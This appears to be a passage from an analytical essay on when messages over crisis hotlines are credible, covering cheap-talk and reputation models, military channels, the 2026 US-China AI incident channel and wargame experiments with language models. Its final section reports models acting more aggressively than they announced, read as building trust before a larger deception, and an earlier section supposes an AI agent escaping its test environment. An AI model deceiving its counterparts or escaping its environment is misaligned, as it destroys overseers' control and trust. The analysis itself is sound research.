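The receiver clears the midpoint of whichever band the sender reports. If the true need is 0.30, the sender would like 0.32. An honest report gets it 0.26, which is 0.06 too little, and an exaggerated one gets it 0.50, which is 0.18 too much, so the sender tells the truth.

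The bands widen towards the top because the sender is tempted to exaggerate upwards. A sender whose need lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, and this makes each band 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest band has length ℓ, then N bands have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hence

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

the formula that Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use to test language models. The shortest band must have a positive length, so the sender can use N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.02, five messages give 0.8 and pass. Six give 1.2 and fail.

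Even five vague messages greatly reduce the receiver's error. If the receiver hears nothing useful and always clears half the sky, its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the five bands, it is about 0.0065. The sender gains too. As a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, the receiver's action is right on average whatever the sender does, so the sender can't raise the average action and is better off when the action follows the truth closely.

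Now suppose the same two rivals are arguing over a valley. Here t is the share the sender would fight for, and the receiver wants to concede just enough to avoid a war. The sender would like 0.3 more than that. Even two messages now give 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is above 1, so they fail. Suppose "we want little" brings a concession close to 0 and "we want a lot" brings about 0.5. Even a sender who wouldn't fight for any of the valley would like 0.3 of it, and 0.5 is closer to that than 0 is. Every sender therefore says "a lot", and the receiver learns nothing.

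The number of distinct messages that can be credible falls quickly as the two sides' interests diverge. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the limits in terms of b, the size of that divergence. Two messages require b to be below 1/4, three require it to be below 1/12, and four require it to be below 1/24.

The values 0.02 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody has measured b for a real air force. The comparison still shows that the same rivals, who dislike each other just as much in both cases, can exchange informative messages on one subject and uninformative ones on another. The Russian warnings of shelling fit this pattern, as does India's unpersuasive assurance on 7 May 2025 that its strikes were limited.

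Submarine notices give vague launch areas, which resemble the model's bands, to hide the submarines. The vagueness in the model comes instead from a temptation to exaggerate.

The model assumes that both sides know b, but in practice a general staff has to guess it, and one that overestimates its rival's hostility will ignore messages it should have believed. The model also assumes that the receiver hears the message, so it can't explain why Chinese officials refused American calls.

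### What a liar stands to lose

Crawford and Sobel's sender speaks once. Officers on a standing line expect to speak again next week, and a lie may cost them the line. Let g be what a government gains from a lie now, and q the chance that the other side catches the lie and ends the channel. Let v be what the channel is worth to the liar in each period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that the liar gives to the next period compared with this one. Losing the channel costs

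δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ),

and the liar pays that cost with probability q. Honesty therefore pays when

g ≤ qδv / (1 − δ).

If v is 1, the right-hand side gives the largest temptation that the channel can withstand, measured in periods' worth of the channel:

| Situation | q | δ | Largest temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side can usually check | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| The other side can seldom check | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
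| The other side can usually check, but war is close | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Making lies hard to detect cuts the limit to an eighth. Bringing the rivals to the brink of war cuts it to about a twentieth, even though detection is as likely as before. This is because the weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. A government that expects to be fighting tomorrow has little use for next month's flight notices, so the fear of losing them hardly deters it from lying.

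Reputation is weakest in the crises for which governments build hotlines. In such a crisis, a receiver can still believe a message if the sender would gain nothing by lying, or if the receiver can check the message before acting. President Johnson's message about the *Liberty* came close to meeting the second condition.

The formula assumes that one proven lie ends the channel forever, which is too harsh a penalty. The victim usually needs the line as much as the liar does, and Russia's announced suspensions in Syria lasted weeks at most. If the victim stays away for only three periods, the liar loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4. With q at 0.8, the limit falls from 7.2 to just under 2. A threat to close the line permanently would deter more lies if believed, but neither side would believe it.

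*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) addresses this difficulty by excluding punishments that both sides would rather call off. In the same example with the number t, extremely patient players can still communicate however large b is, and as b grows without limit, the receiver's average loss can be held to about 0.017, a fifth of its loss from babbling. In return for the information, the receiver moves its action part of the way towards what the sender wants. Rivals in a long and stable quarrel might therefore exchange some honest information even about territory, if each regularly gave the other something for it. The result depends on extreme patience, which governments at war seldom have.

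The condition also applies to a receiver who is tempted to misuse what it learns, with g as the gain from misuse and v as the channel's worth to the receiver. If v is 0, the limit is 0, so any gain is enough to make misuse worthwhile, even when investigators are certain to find out. The United Nations' list of Syrian hospitals was worth very little to Russia. The military line was worth more to Russia because it helped keep Russian pilots alive.

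A liar also loses more when news of the lie spreads further. In Sartori's theory of diplomacy, a state that has bluffed is less likely to be believed in later disputes. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) places Sartori's work among several theories of how talk can change adversaries' beliefs even when it carries no direct penalty. A single reputation shared across channels is a stronger guarantee of honesty than a separate reputation on each. If one lie would lose a state three channels, each worth 1 per period, the limit in the top row of the table triples to 21.6.

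A channel that depends on a state's general reputation for honesty is more fragile, because a lie about war aims would also destroy belief in flight notices. The cases seem closer to Downs and Jones's account, in which a state has separate reputations on different issues. In Syria, this separation made the flight-safety hotline easier to protect from the wider dispute, but it also reduced the consequences Russia faced for any lies about its war aims.

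### Saving credibility for one large lie

A long record of honesty can be a reason for caution. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it can then benefit from using that credibility to deceive. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the idea to politics and mention confidence-building measures between states as one setting. They write that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend because this increases what it can do later.

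In the repeated game, a sender can tell the truth for years and then lie in a crisis without having planned to. Suppose the sender lies only when the gain exceeds a limit of 7.2, and lying in a routine message never gains it more than 0.5. It will be truthful until a crisis makes one lie worth 20. Its character and the way it calculates will not have changed, and the receiver will have had no earlier lie to learn from.

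A record of true messages is evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would sometimes have lied in messages of that kind. Suppose an officer thinks the other side is equally likely to be honest or waiting to deceive. If a deceiver would have lied in one routine message out of ten, 30 true messages in a row raise the officer's confidence that the other side is honest from 50 per cent to about 96. If a deceiver would never lie about a routine matter, that confidence stays at 50 per cent however many true messages arrive. The 25,000 notices that Washington and Moscow exchanged under New START were therefore good evidence about the next notice of the same kind, but poor evidence about a message that might decide a war.

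*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) looks at the problem from the deceiver's side. Double agents, broken codes and sudden departures from standard procedure can all produce a surprise, but using one usually risks revealing it, so a leader must decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important. Two of the paper's conclusions apply directly to crisis channels. Leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large, and better means of observation may increase the potential for deception. For example, a staff that has watched a neighbour hold the same exercise every spring may relax when it sees the troops assemble again. Suspicion also carries risks. Pakistan's army did not relax when it saw India's Brasstacks exercise, and the result was a scare.

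A receiver can also wait before exploiting the information it is given. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have secret information about a target and doesn't act on it at first. The target concludes that the spy knows nothing and becomes less careful, which makes the information more useful later. An aid group that sends in a clinic's coordinates and sees no attack for a year has the same difficulty telling whether the receiver is respecting the clinic or waiting.

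No government in these cases is known to have used a well-established crisis channel to tell one large, successful lie. The Russian officers who denied any connection with the column attacking American troops in February 2018 may have been lying, but their denial left the Americans freer to bomb it. The absence of examples is only mildly reassuring, because wars between these governments have been few and short, and such a lie would be most tempting at the start of a long war.

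Narrow channels offer some protection against deception that doesn't depend on the sender's character. A launch notice covers so little, and satellites can check it so quickly, that nobody could hide a large attack behind one for more than a few minutes. The rules limit how big a lie the sender can tell by limiting what the sender can say. On the Moscow–Washington hotline, a leader can write anything and so can tell a much bigger lie, which means a good record there should count for less.

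### Who else is listening

A sender who would be honest with an adversary in private may have good reason to lie if anyone else can hear. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyse a speaker who addresses two listeners, either separately or together. For each listener and each of two possible truths, they define what the speaker gains if that listener acts on the truth rather than its opposite. The speaker can be honest with one listener in private if both gains from that listener are positive. In public, the speaker's total gain from the two listeners must be positive for each truth.

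Suppose an admiral knows whether his pilot caused a near-collision. He gains 2 if the foreign admiral believes the truth, whether or not the pilot was to blame, because they can then prevent another near-collision. He also gains 5 if the public at home correctly believes that the pilot was innocent, and loses 5 if it correctly believes that the pilot was at fault. He has no reason to lie in a private meeting with the foreign admiral. In public, admitting fault would bring him 2 − 5 = −3, so he would deny it. The foreign admiral knows this and therefore learns nothing from a public denial, even a true one.

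Farrell and Gibbons use the term "subversion" for cases where the presence of one listener ruins the speaker's credibility with another. They suggest in a note that if all negotiating statements at summits were public, only "vacuous posturing" might remain. Their argument supports Winkler's view that the privacy of the naval reviews was essential to the 1972 agreement, and it suggests why the American and Chinese militaries gain little from arguing through online videos.

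Publicity can also help. If the public at home cared less, so that an admission lost the admiral only 1, he would gain 2 − 1 = 1 by making it publicly and would be honest in front of everyone. He would then be honest at home because the foreign listener could hear him too. Two listeners can even make a speaker honest in public when the speaker would lie to either of them alone. A government that has just bombed a neighbour wants the neighbour to think the attack is over and angry voters to think it has only begun. A public statement can't do both, so each listener has more reason to believe it.

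India publicly described its first strikes in May 2025 as measured, and that description may have been somewhat credible. Pakistan still retaliated, but this is weak evidence that it disbelieved India, because its commanders intended to respond whatever India planned next.

The argument changes when the speaker can prove what it says. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that speaking to two listeners in public then no longer makes a speaker honest if it would conceal the truth from each in private. Instead, a speaker may reveal everything to each listener separately but not to both together. For example, a navy with film of a dangerous manoeuvre might show it to the other navy, and separately to its own politicians, but refuse to release it publicly. So there is still a case for closed meetings even when the evidence is better.

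Privacy also makes it easier to withdraw a threat. Trager cites work by Kurizaki on states that threaten privately to avoid arousing the public in the country they threaten. General Zarudnitsky's ultimatum about al-Tanf reached the American commander by telephone, and when the Russians let it lapse, neither government had to explain itself to voters.

### The cases side by side

The models point to two conditions, shared interest and checking, and the cases suggest four more that might matter. The table compares the channels on all six. The entries are judgements, and for several channels they would vary with the kind of message.

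| Channel | Shared interest in true messages | Can the receiver check? | Routine use | Who operates it | Insulation from politics | Room for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Varies with the subject | Sometimes | Test messages; rare real ones | Heads of government | Low | Large, as any subject is allowed |
| Launch notices, 1988 agreement | Strong | Yes, within minutes | Regular | Staff of two centres | High | Small |
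| 1972 naval agreement | Strong, unless a government orders harassment | Mostly, with film and logs | Yearly reviews, complaints between them | Naval officers | High until 2014, lower since | Small |
| Military line in Syria | Strong on flights, weak on ground fighting | Yes for aircraft, poorly for ground forces | 10 to 20 calls a day in 2017 | Colonels and interpreters | Fairly high | Moderate |
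| UN hospital list | Weak | Locations yes, how recipients used them no | Notices in one direction | UN humanitarian office | Low | Large |
| India–Pakistan army line | Strong when both want quiet | Yes, along the boundary | Weekly | Army operations staffs | Fairly high | Small |
| US–China defence link | Disputed | Often, but after the event | Rare | Defence ministries, with party approval in Beijing | Low | Moderate, as Beijing fears safer surveillance |

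Seven channels are too few to tell which of the six conditions kept some of them believable, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. For example, subjects that can be checked suit routine exchanges, which governments are happy to leave to officers. Comparing pairs of channels that differ in only one or two respects is more useful.

The best comparison is between two kinds of missile notice that the United States and Russia exchanged. In 2023 both governments stopped sending New START notices but kept sending launch notices. Both kinds were in routine use and were handled by the same operators on the same equipment, so none of these factors can explain why only the launch notices continued. Shared interest is a better explanation, since a government endangered itself by withholding a launch notice but not by withholding a New START notice.

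Syria offers another useful comparison, between the calls about aircraft and the less reliable calls about ground forces. Both involved the same governments and the same war, but the two sides could check messages about aircraft more easily and had a stronger shared interest in those messages being true. Because these two differences occurred together, the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

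The hospital list helps explain why some channels failed, because its coordinates for three bombed centres were correct. Even accurate, checkable messages fail if the receiver wants the harm they are meant to prevent.

Routine use seems to help less than its advocates think. Thousands of reliable missile notices did not make messages about election hacking on the same link any more credible. Weekly calls helped the Indian and Pakistani generals arrange a ceasefire quickly in May 2025, but hadn't made Pakistan willing to talk three days earlier.

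Insulating a channel from other disputes affects whether it stays open more than whether its messages are true. The 1972 US-Soviet and 1998 US-China maritime agreements contain similar rules, but the Soviet reviews went ahead after the invasion of Afghanistan, while China cancelled its meetings over a visit to Taiwan. Insulation may not be the only reason for the difference, since China may also have valued the meetings less and been more willing to give them up.

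Who runs a channel matters mostly because it affects the other conditions. Military officers are better placed than presidents to check an excuse for a ship's turn and to stay out of politics, unless they must wait for permission to speak.

Two cases fit the models badly. In September 2017 Russian jets bombed a position where Russia knew American-led advisers were present, although this risked a fight with a stronger air force. The commander may have thought the Americans would tolerate it, or may have wanted to find out whether they would. The second case is the Moscow–Washington hotline, which both governments have kept for more than 60 years although it has little routine use, is poorly insulated and leaves much room for exploitation. They may have kept it only because it costs so little.

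### Wars that did not happen

No nuclear war has broken out between governments with a hotline, but this is weak evidence that hotlines work, because accidental wars are rare with or without one. Suppose that one serious crisis in 50 would end in accidental war without a line, and that a good line halves the risk to one in 100. The chance of getting through 50 crises without a war, which would be a long record for any pair of rivals, is then about 61 per cent if the line works and 36 per cent if it does nothing. After such a record, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only about 62 per cent confident that the line works.

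Peace after a hotline call does not prove that the call prevented war, because other crises ended without war when channels went unused or unanswered for hours. Neither side sent a hotline message during the false American warning of a Soviet attack in November 1979 or the Able Archer exercise in 1983. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador couldn't get an answer for half a day.

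The comparison is even harder because governments usually create channels just after a scare. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline after the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet navies negotiated after the collisions and crashes of the late 1960s, and India and Pakistan began weekly calls after the scares of 1987 and 1990. A more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever anyone does, so some of the reported fall in naval incidents after 1972 might have happened anyway.

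Rivals who agree on a channel may also want calm more than those who don't, in which case they would have had fewer accidents even without it. But leaders use hotlines in their most dangerous moments, so crises with messages will look worse than crises without them, which makes the channels seem less effective than they are.

The surviving evidence is selective too. Governments decide which calls to disclose, and officers who ran a line have reasons to praise it. A call that prevented an accident may leave no public record, while a refused call after a shootdown makes the news within a day. It is hard to tell whether these biases make the channels look more or less effective than they were. American accounts also outnumber Russian and Chinese ones in nearly every case.

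Smaller effects are easier to establish than prevented wars. When the Russians telephoned about the bombing near Deir ez-Zor in September 2016, the American pilots were in the middle of the attack and would almost certainly have continued without the call. In June 1967, Johnson's hotline complaint about Soviet press reports succeeded after a protest through diplomats had achieved little, which suggests that the complaint would have had little effect without the hotline. Neither example shows that a line prevented a wider war.

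The models need the same suspicion. Once a channel has failed, it is easy to conclude that b was large or q was small. The numbers in this section did not come from archives, and a flexible enough choice of them would fit almost any outcome. A fairer test would be to rate a new channel on shared interest, checking and the other conditions before its first crisis, and record then which of its messages the other side should believe.

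## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but there is no public sign that either government has used it. It would let officials talk to each other about AI, rather than connect AI systems directly. The only public details so far are one sentence in each government's account of a summit and some remarks by the American treasury secretary. Researchers have proposed much more detailed versions.

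### Two announcements

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but that dialogue did not outlast the Biden administration, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

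Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed the alert system, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings in New York.

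Late on 25 September the White House announced the result in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI", and puts the next exchange "in November".

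According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text suggests that Beijing did not feel bound to use it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything, so a literal reader could argue that an "SI incident" excludes most accidents with today's systems. Trump means AI in general, and the difference will probably matter only if a government wants an excuse not to report an incident.

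### What the texts leave open

ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. The statement also promised a separate memorandum on military crises. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other.

Before the summit, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, but the published texts refer only to "incidents", which could include anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a runaway drone. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published on Substack, proposes limiting the channel to malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and unintended effects across borders. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go to other channels. This division is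 sensible, but it requires officials to know whether an act was deliberate, which may be what they are calling to find out.

Neither text names the people who would answer. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. In 2026 the treasury secretary has done most of the talking for Washington. None of these offices runs an AI laboratory or a power grid, so a warning about an escaped system would have to go from a company to its government, then to the other government, and then to whoever operates the threatened computers. A similar relay failed in 1995, when Norway's notice of its research rocket reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the early-warning crews.

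The choice of office also affects whether the channel will stay open during a dispute. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 talks largely as part of a wider effort to steady relations, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing still sees AI talks that way, it has a reason to suspend them when relations worsen, as it did with the maritime meetings in 2022.

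The texts set no deadline for acknowledging or answering an alert. After the 2001 collision near Hainan, the American ambassador waited about 12 hours for an answer, and software can spread widely in that time. The texts also don't specify what should follow an alert, such as whether the sender must answer questions, help repair the damage or pay for it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

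Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the September agreement would let each government warn the other directly of a serious incident. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. He added that their interests would not always coincide. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

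It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, since neither government appears to have announced a session in November. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation on 19 November as the promised exchange.

The leaders discussed AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control, Xinhua reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish such guardrails but did not discuss a definition of superintelligence. The article, a brief summary on a financial news site, does not explain what the guardrails are. Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*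 (2026).

Bessent described the most definite result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. These are different promises, because armed forces make many decisions that are not major operations. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention the incident channel.

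The understanding could still affect what people say over that channel. If both governments have promised that a person takes part in every major military action, a government that blames a machine for an attack admits breaking that promise. This makes the excuse slightly less attractive, though only for military systems.

### The earlier case for an AI hotline

Proposals for such a line predate the agreement. Ruhl, of Founders Pledge, argued in the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024) that the two countries should not wait for AI's equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl suggested either a dedicated line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, and described two situations in which a government might want it.

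In one scenario, an American autonomous system malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military might want to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. Like the bomber pilot's claim to be on an exercise, this message alone should not persuade anyone, because an American commander would want Chinese forces to hold their fire whether the drones had malfunctioned or were attacking.

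The Americans could make the message more convincing by adding that the Chinese were free to shoot the drones down, which a commander planning an attack would not want to say. The message could be useful even if the Chinese did not believe it, as Russia's message disowning the attackers in Syria was in February 2018.

In Ruhl's other situation, the most advanced model at a civilian laboratory in a third country starts behaving strangely. It accumulates resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China finds out and wants to call Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act.

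This call is much easier to believe. Both governments want the model stopped, neither has to admit a fault, and American officials can look for the same activity in their own markets and networks. But American and Chinese laboratories lead the field, so a model capable of this is more likely to come from one of them. The caller would then have to admit a failure or accuse the other government of one, and the two sides' interests would be less aligned.

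Ruhl also proposed that the two countries announce new military systems that use AI and large training runs, in which a company builds a new model. He compared this to the 1971 US–Soviet agreement that required warnings of some missile launches. The comparison is weak for training runs, because the other side may mistake an unannounced missile test for an attack, while hiding a training run mostly protects a commercial and military secret. Training notices would therefore be easy to withhold in a quarrel, like the New START notices that the United States and Russia stopped sending in 2023.

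People have drawn opposite conclusions from China's record of unanswered calls. An article in China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of the trouble with earlier lines. Ruhl thought the same record was a reason to work harder to build a shared habit of using hotlines.

*Before the first AI crisis*, a 2026 paper by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy for the Institute for Security and Technology, also argued that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Kelly had already taken part in unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall, both Americans, describe using these meetings to test ideas and look for common ground on loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

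The older channels suggest a limit to this argument, since years of routine missile notices did not make Russia and the United States believe each other about hacking. A better reason to want routine traffic on the AI channel is that it could make the channel valuable enough for the fear of losing it to deter lies. A channel that has never carried a useful message is worth very little. If engineers on both sides came to rely on this one for useful information, such as reports of faults in widely used software, each government would lose more by lying over it.

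In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue to organise such traffic. The two countries would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review each incident afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement because they think it shows that the two countries can sustain regular talks on a narrow subject that both find useful. The maritime talks have lasted, but China cancelled them in 2022, when tension was highest.

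### What an alert might contain

Experts in both countries were worried about AI accidents before the agreement. In early September, Xiao (2026) pointed to a growing number of incidents with the most advanced AI systems in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The same month, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that recent incidents made it urgent to talk with China about loss of control over AI.

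Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions on its own, and that the agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a Chinese company. Washington could tell Beijing some or all of the following:

| Part of the alert | Can China check it soon? | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent got out and which Chinese systems it entered | Yes, in the victim's own logs | Little that the victim could not find |
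| The accounts and internet addresses it used | Yes | Part of the American company's network |
| The software flaw it exploited | Yes, by testing | A flaw that China could use against others |
| Whether it is still running or has copied itself | Only partly | How far the company has lost control |
| What task the company had given it | No | What the company was testing |
| That nobody ordered the intrusion | No | Nothing |

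Beijing would most want to know whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and it could not check the answer. The company could hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, but it could edit them first. The Chinese victim's records would expose some changes to the log, but none to the instructions. Launch notices largely avoid this problem, because the receiver can watch the missile. They are also sent 24 hours ahead, which is impossible for an escape. The closer precedent is President Johnson's 1967 message about the *Liberty*, in which he explained aircraft that were already in the air.

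An alert would also help a competitor by revealing that an American company had a model able to break out of its test environment, and perhaps how the model did it. The two governments are openly competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip dispute as unresolved.

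Secrecy is a weaker objection than it first appears. A Chinese victim that traced the intrusion might learn much of what a warning would reveal anyway. The sender could also leave out the task and the flaw at first and still give the victim enough to shut the agent out. The objection is much stronger for military systems and for models that a company has not announced. A government might well stay silent about those in the hope that nobody had noticed.

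### An accident, or an attack with an excuse

Chinese researchers worry about the same misunderstanding that Bessent mentioned. In a June 2026 report, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that the other side could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as intentional escalation. A government could use the channel to correct that mistake, but it could also release an AI agent into its rival's networks on purpose and then use the channel to claim it was an accident.

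Whether the receiver should believe the call depends on how often each kind of sender would make it. Suppose that Chinese officials find an intrusion and at first think accident and attack equally likely. Let a be the chance that Washington would send a certain message after a real accident, and d the chance that it would send the same message after a deliberate attack. Once the message arrives, the officials' confidence that it was an accident should be

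a / (a + d).

If the message doesn't come, their confidence should be (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − d)). With invented but plausible numbers, this gives:

| What Chinese officials receive | Chance after an accident | Chance after an attack | Confidence that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare statement that it was an accident | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| An early warning with enough detail to shut the agent out | 50% | 5% | 91% |
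| No early warning | 50% | 95% | 34% |

The bare statement conveys almost no information, because an attacker would make it almost as readily as an honest government. The early warning is persuasive because an attacker who sent one would spoil its own attack. The warning has to come early, because an attacker who has already copied the files loses little by sharing details. An attacker who has released five agents can also report one of them to protect the other four.

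The last row shows a drawback of having a channel. Once both sides expect warnings, silence suggests guilt, even though a government may be silent only because a company has not reported an escape or does not yet know about it. The 50 per cent chance of a warning after an accident allows for this. If American companies had to report escapes to their government within an hour, that chance would rise, but American silence would then look even more suspicious.

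A government that reports a second accidental escape into the same ministry's network can also expect less patience, and after a third the receiver will probably not care whether it was an accident or an attack. The useful question then is whether the sender will change how it tests its agents. The receiver can judge this by whether the intrusions stop, much as the American and Soviet navies judged each other's promises after complaints.

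Accusations will be harder to handle than confessions. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. If Washington sends such a complaint over the channel, it will learn almost nothing from a denial, as was the case when it messaged Moscow about election hacking in 2016.

### Starting with a vague agreement

The agreement does not specify incidents, offices or deadlines, but it was probably the only kind available in September. To list reportable incidents, each government would have had to discuss what its companies and armed forces might do by accident. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Many people in Washington also worry about losing that lead. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supported crisis channels in May because they would not constrain American AI development,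 but warned that talks could drift towards enforceable limits.

A list might also have become outdated quickly. Ruhl argued that measures tied to current capabilities stay relevant for only a few months. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, recommended starting with easy exchanges of information on subjects where interests align before moving gradually to more serious cooperation. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable.

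Earlier agreements also left difficult matters open. The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency, and the 1972 naval agreement never settled how close ships could come. But both specified how messages would be sent, and the United States and China have published nothing comparable for AI incidents. China's refusal to take Austin's call in 2023 suggests that even a written procedure may not be enough.

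Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions as the first task. Those will take a long time, but the two governments could settle simpler things without them, such as which office answers at night, how soon it must acknowledge an alert, and who warns the companies at risk. They could then test the line every day, as Washington and Moscow do with theirs. None of this would reveal what any model can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

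## What experiments show about AI agents that signal and deceive

The September 2026 agreement connects officials rather than AI agents, and there is no history of direct AI-to-AI channels to examine. The nearest evidence comes from games in which researchers let AI agents message each other before acting. The agents are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and nearly everything they tell each other is cheap talk.

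Early results were discouraging. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at a human level. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that such work revealed both skill at bargaining and a troubling tendency to deceive. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models they tested were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons.

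### Saying one thing and doing another in a nuclear crisis

Payne's own experiment separates what a model announces from what it does. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, and the more aggressive side generally gained territory. A lead of five points won the game.

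Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if it fell within 50 points of it:

| Model | Matched | More aggressive than announced | Less aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

How closely Claude's actions matched its announcements seemed to depend on the stakes. They matched 84 per cent of the time below 200 points, a range that stops short of any nuclear explosion. Between 200 and 500 points they matched only 27 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and going further than announced when they were high. That would be the danger Sobel described, in which a sender builds credibility in order to tell a large lie later.

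The measurements probably exaggerate this pattern. The steps low on the scale are small, so a model that announced a formal protest (3 points) and then sent troops on border incursions (50 points) would count as having kept its word. Higher up, neighbouring steps are 100 points or more apart, so a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to have sorted the turns by what Claude did, not by what it announced. If Claude announced something mild and then used a nuclear weapon, the deception itself would put that turn in the high group. These figures don't show how often a mild announcement is followed by a harsh action, which is what an opponent needs to know.

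Each model could see its opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and serious betrayals for longer. Payne finds it striking that opponents never adjusted to Claude's pattern. The opponents may have had less to learn than Payne suggests, since Claude went well beyond what it had announced on fewer than one turn in five.

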